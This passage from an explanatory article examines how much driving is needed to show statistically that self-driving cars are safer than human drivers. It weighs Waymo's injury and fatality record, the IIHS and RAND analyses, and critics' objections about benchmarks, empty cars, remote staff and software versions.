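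The robot could therefore fail about one time in seven. For larger numbers of trials, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of trials. To show that a robot fails less than 1 percent of the time, its developers need 299 attempts without a failure, and for 0.1 percent they need 2,995. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the situations where people will use the robot, so three thousand successes at one table are little evidence of how it will perform at another.

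Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation that Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, also discusses. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently at that rate, a fleet has to drive

3.00 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate is no higher. The 3.00 is the natural logarithm of 20, which comes from the same 5 percent. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. A fleet that is only slightly safer than human drivers needs far more, because a small difference is hard to distinguish from chance. RAND concluded that a demonstration might take hundreds of billions of miles.

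No company can drive that far before it starts a service, so companies have to judge safety from simulation, private test tracks and drives with a supervisor on board. They can only check that judgement against the road record later. Waymo now has enough miles to make the comparison for injuries, which are much more common than deaths.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. On its safety page, Waymo compares its crashes there with an estimate for average human drivers over the same distance. It counts every crash of a given severity, whoever was at fault.

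| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The intervals are based on the number of Waymo crashes in each category and treat the human benchmark as exact, so they account for chance variation in those counts but not for errors in the benchmark. The first interval is wide because Waymo had only about three crashes in that category, compared with 58 expected from human drivers.

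Waymo calculates the human crash rates from police reports and official mileage estimates for the same counties, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because dense city centres have more crashes. About 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent.

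The comparison also has to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed after 100. A company can only count its own cars, so comparing its rate with human crashes divided by human miles would make its fleet look about twice as dangerous as it is.

Waymo's researchers published the method in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Their 2025 article covers 56.7 million miles, and Waymo summarises its results as 92 percent fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections. The later figures use the same method, but not all of them have been peer-reviewed.

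The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from human drivers. For rear-end crashes, the figures are 88 and 169, a reduction of only 48 percent. A well-driven car can avoid hitting the vehicle in front, but it has less control over whether it is hit from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 and finds that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them.

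### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had to report even trivial contact, while human drivers often do not report a dented bumper. The researchers therefore read the description of every crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

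They counted 64 such crashes involving Waymo vehicles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 60 to 75 percent. Its rate of crashes with known injuries was 81 percent lower.

The result depends heavily on that judgement. The researchers were confident about only 25 of the 64 crashes and included the other 39 as "maybe", which raised Waymo's rate. With only the 25, the rate would be 88 percent lower than that of human drivers. If the researchers had counted all 372 driverless incidents in their sample, Waymo's rate would have been nearly twice the human rate, although most were minor contacts of a kind people seldom report.

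The human benchmarks also differ widely. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. They used the whole urban area, did not give extra weight to the busiest streets and did not correct for unreported crashes. Even against their lower figure, Waymo's current San Francisco rate of 0.67 would be about half that of human drivers. The finding that Waymo has fewer injury crashes is therefore well supported, but the size of the reduction depends on the benchmark. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little by 2024, Teoh and colleagues found almost no difference in overall crash rates.

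Neither comparison covers freeways, where Waymo's cars later drove into closed lanes, and neither applies to other companies. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors.

### The dispute over deaths

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collects objections from several researchers. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, or about one per 64 million miles. American drivers average about one death per 80 million miles.

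The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that the two figures count different things. The first divides Waymo's miles by the number of fatal crashes its cars were involved in, and the second divides everybody's miles by the number of deaths. Most fatal crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the first method makes any fleet look worse. By that method, human drivers are involved in a fatal crash about every 56 million miles. In one of the two Waymo crashes, a speeding driver hit a line of cars waiting at a traffic light. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit and killed him.

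Another way to make the figures comparable is to divide each death equally among the vehicles involved. Koopman, the engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, prefers this method. Under it, Waymo is assigned a third of a death for the three-vehicle crash and a seventh for the seven-vehicle one, a total of 0.47 deaths in 127 million miles.

Westword now counts three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars and reports that none was considered the Waymo car's fault. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in the third, in Dallas in August 2026, another car hit a man and threw him against the Waymo car. The other two happened before the end of June, by which time Waymo cars had driven 271 million miles. Human drivers, at one fatal crash per 56 million miles, would have had about five over that distance. The record is promising but inconclusive, because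 a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would still have two or fewer about 14 percent of the time.

Koopman has long argued that this question will stay open. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman calculated that at 50,000 rides a week, Waymo would need about 20 years to drive the required 300 million miles without a death. Waymo now drives about 3.7 million miles a week, far more than that calculation assumed, but the fatal crashes have raised the requirement. Koopman more recently estimated that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles, or another nine years at the current pace.

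Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven enough miles to support a conclusion about deaths alone. It also points to a simulated reconstruction of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is weaker evidence than real driving, since the company simulated its own product. The Argument relies instead on injuries and airbag deployments, which are common enough to measure. A car that rarely injures people should also rarely kill them. That inference is reasonable, though it could fail if the software had a fault that rarely caused crashes but made them very severe.

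### Empty cars and remote staff

Koopman also objects that Waymo's cars in California drive about half their miles without a passenger. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, which lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no safer. Teoh and colleagues found that 81 percent of reportable crashes involving empty Waymo cars caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent for occupied ones.

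Empty cars explain at most a small part of the difference. Airbags deploy whether or not anybody is inside, and Waymo's rate of airbag deployments in any vehicle is 82 percent below the benchmark, the same reduction as for injuries. The cars' age does not explain much either. Waymo's cars are newer than average, but in a 25-million-mile insurance study that Swiss Re conducted with Waymo, they had 90 percent fewer injury claims than even recent human-driven models.

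Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, objects that safety figures are incomplete without information on the people who help the cars remotely. Waymo replies that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, found its remote assistance in line with industry practice. An audit of procedures does not show how often the cars need help or how many crashes the staff prevent. This may not matter to passengers, since the help is available to the cars they ride in, but it limits the use of the crash record as evidence about learned policies. The record measures a whole service, which includes several kinds of sensor, restricted routes, remote staff and a separate layer that checks planned paths. Any of these could be compensating for a brittle network.

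### New software and rare hazards

Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions of its software. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's transport research centre Mcity, questions whether adding those miles together makes sense, and Koopman suggests companies "reset the odometer" after a major update. An update in August 2025, for example, introduced Waymo's school bus fault.

Waymo answers that researchers routinely combine versions when they study safety technology, that its recent miles make up most of the total, and that it tests each release separately. Dividing the data by release would also make every estimate less certain. But at Waymo's current mileage, restarting the count with each release would be possible for some outcomes. With no serious-injury crashes, a new release would need about 14 million miles, or four weeks, to show a rate below the human benchmark of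 0.21 per million. For deaths, it would need 275 million miles, or well over a year, and by then Waymo would have replaced the software again.

A crash rate also leaves out dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anybody. Crash statistics omit the school bus fault, which led to no known collision, and the Waymo cars that stopped and blocked intersections when a power cut disabled San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025. Liu estimates that about 95 percent of the situations in which self-driving cars crash or need a person to take over are routine for human drivers.

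The Argument replies that what matters is how often such mistakes happen compared with the human drivers' mistakes that the cars avoid. This is right for total harm, and the injury figures already include every odd mistake that hurt somebody. Koopman thinks the public will still judge robotaxis incident by incident, particularly when children are in danger. Schneier quotes an argument comparing the cars to a new cancer drug, whose maker could not excuse deaths in a trial by pointing out that people die of cancer anyway.

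A low average can also hide a serious risk to a small group. A fault that endangers children at one crossing would add almost nothing to a rate calculated over 271 million miles. The number of failures per encounter, which NHTSA needs for school buses, is more likely to reveal it. By the calculation for robot trials, 299 encounters with stopped school buses without a violation would show a failure rate below 1 percent, and a fleet of thousands of cars could collect that many quickly.
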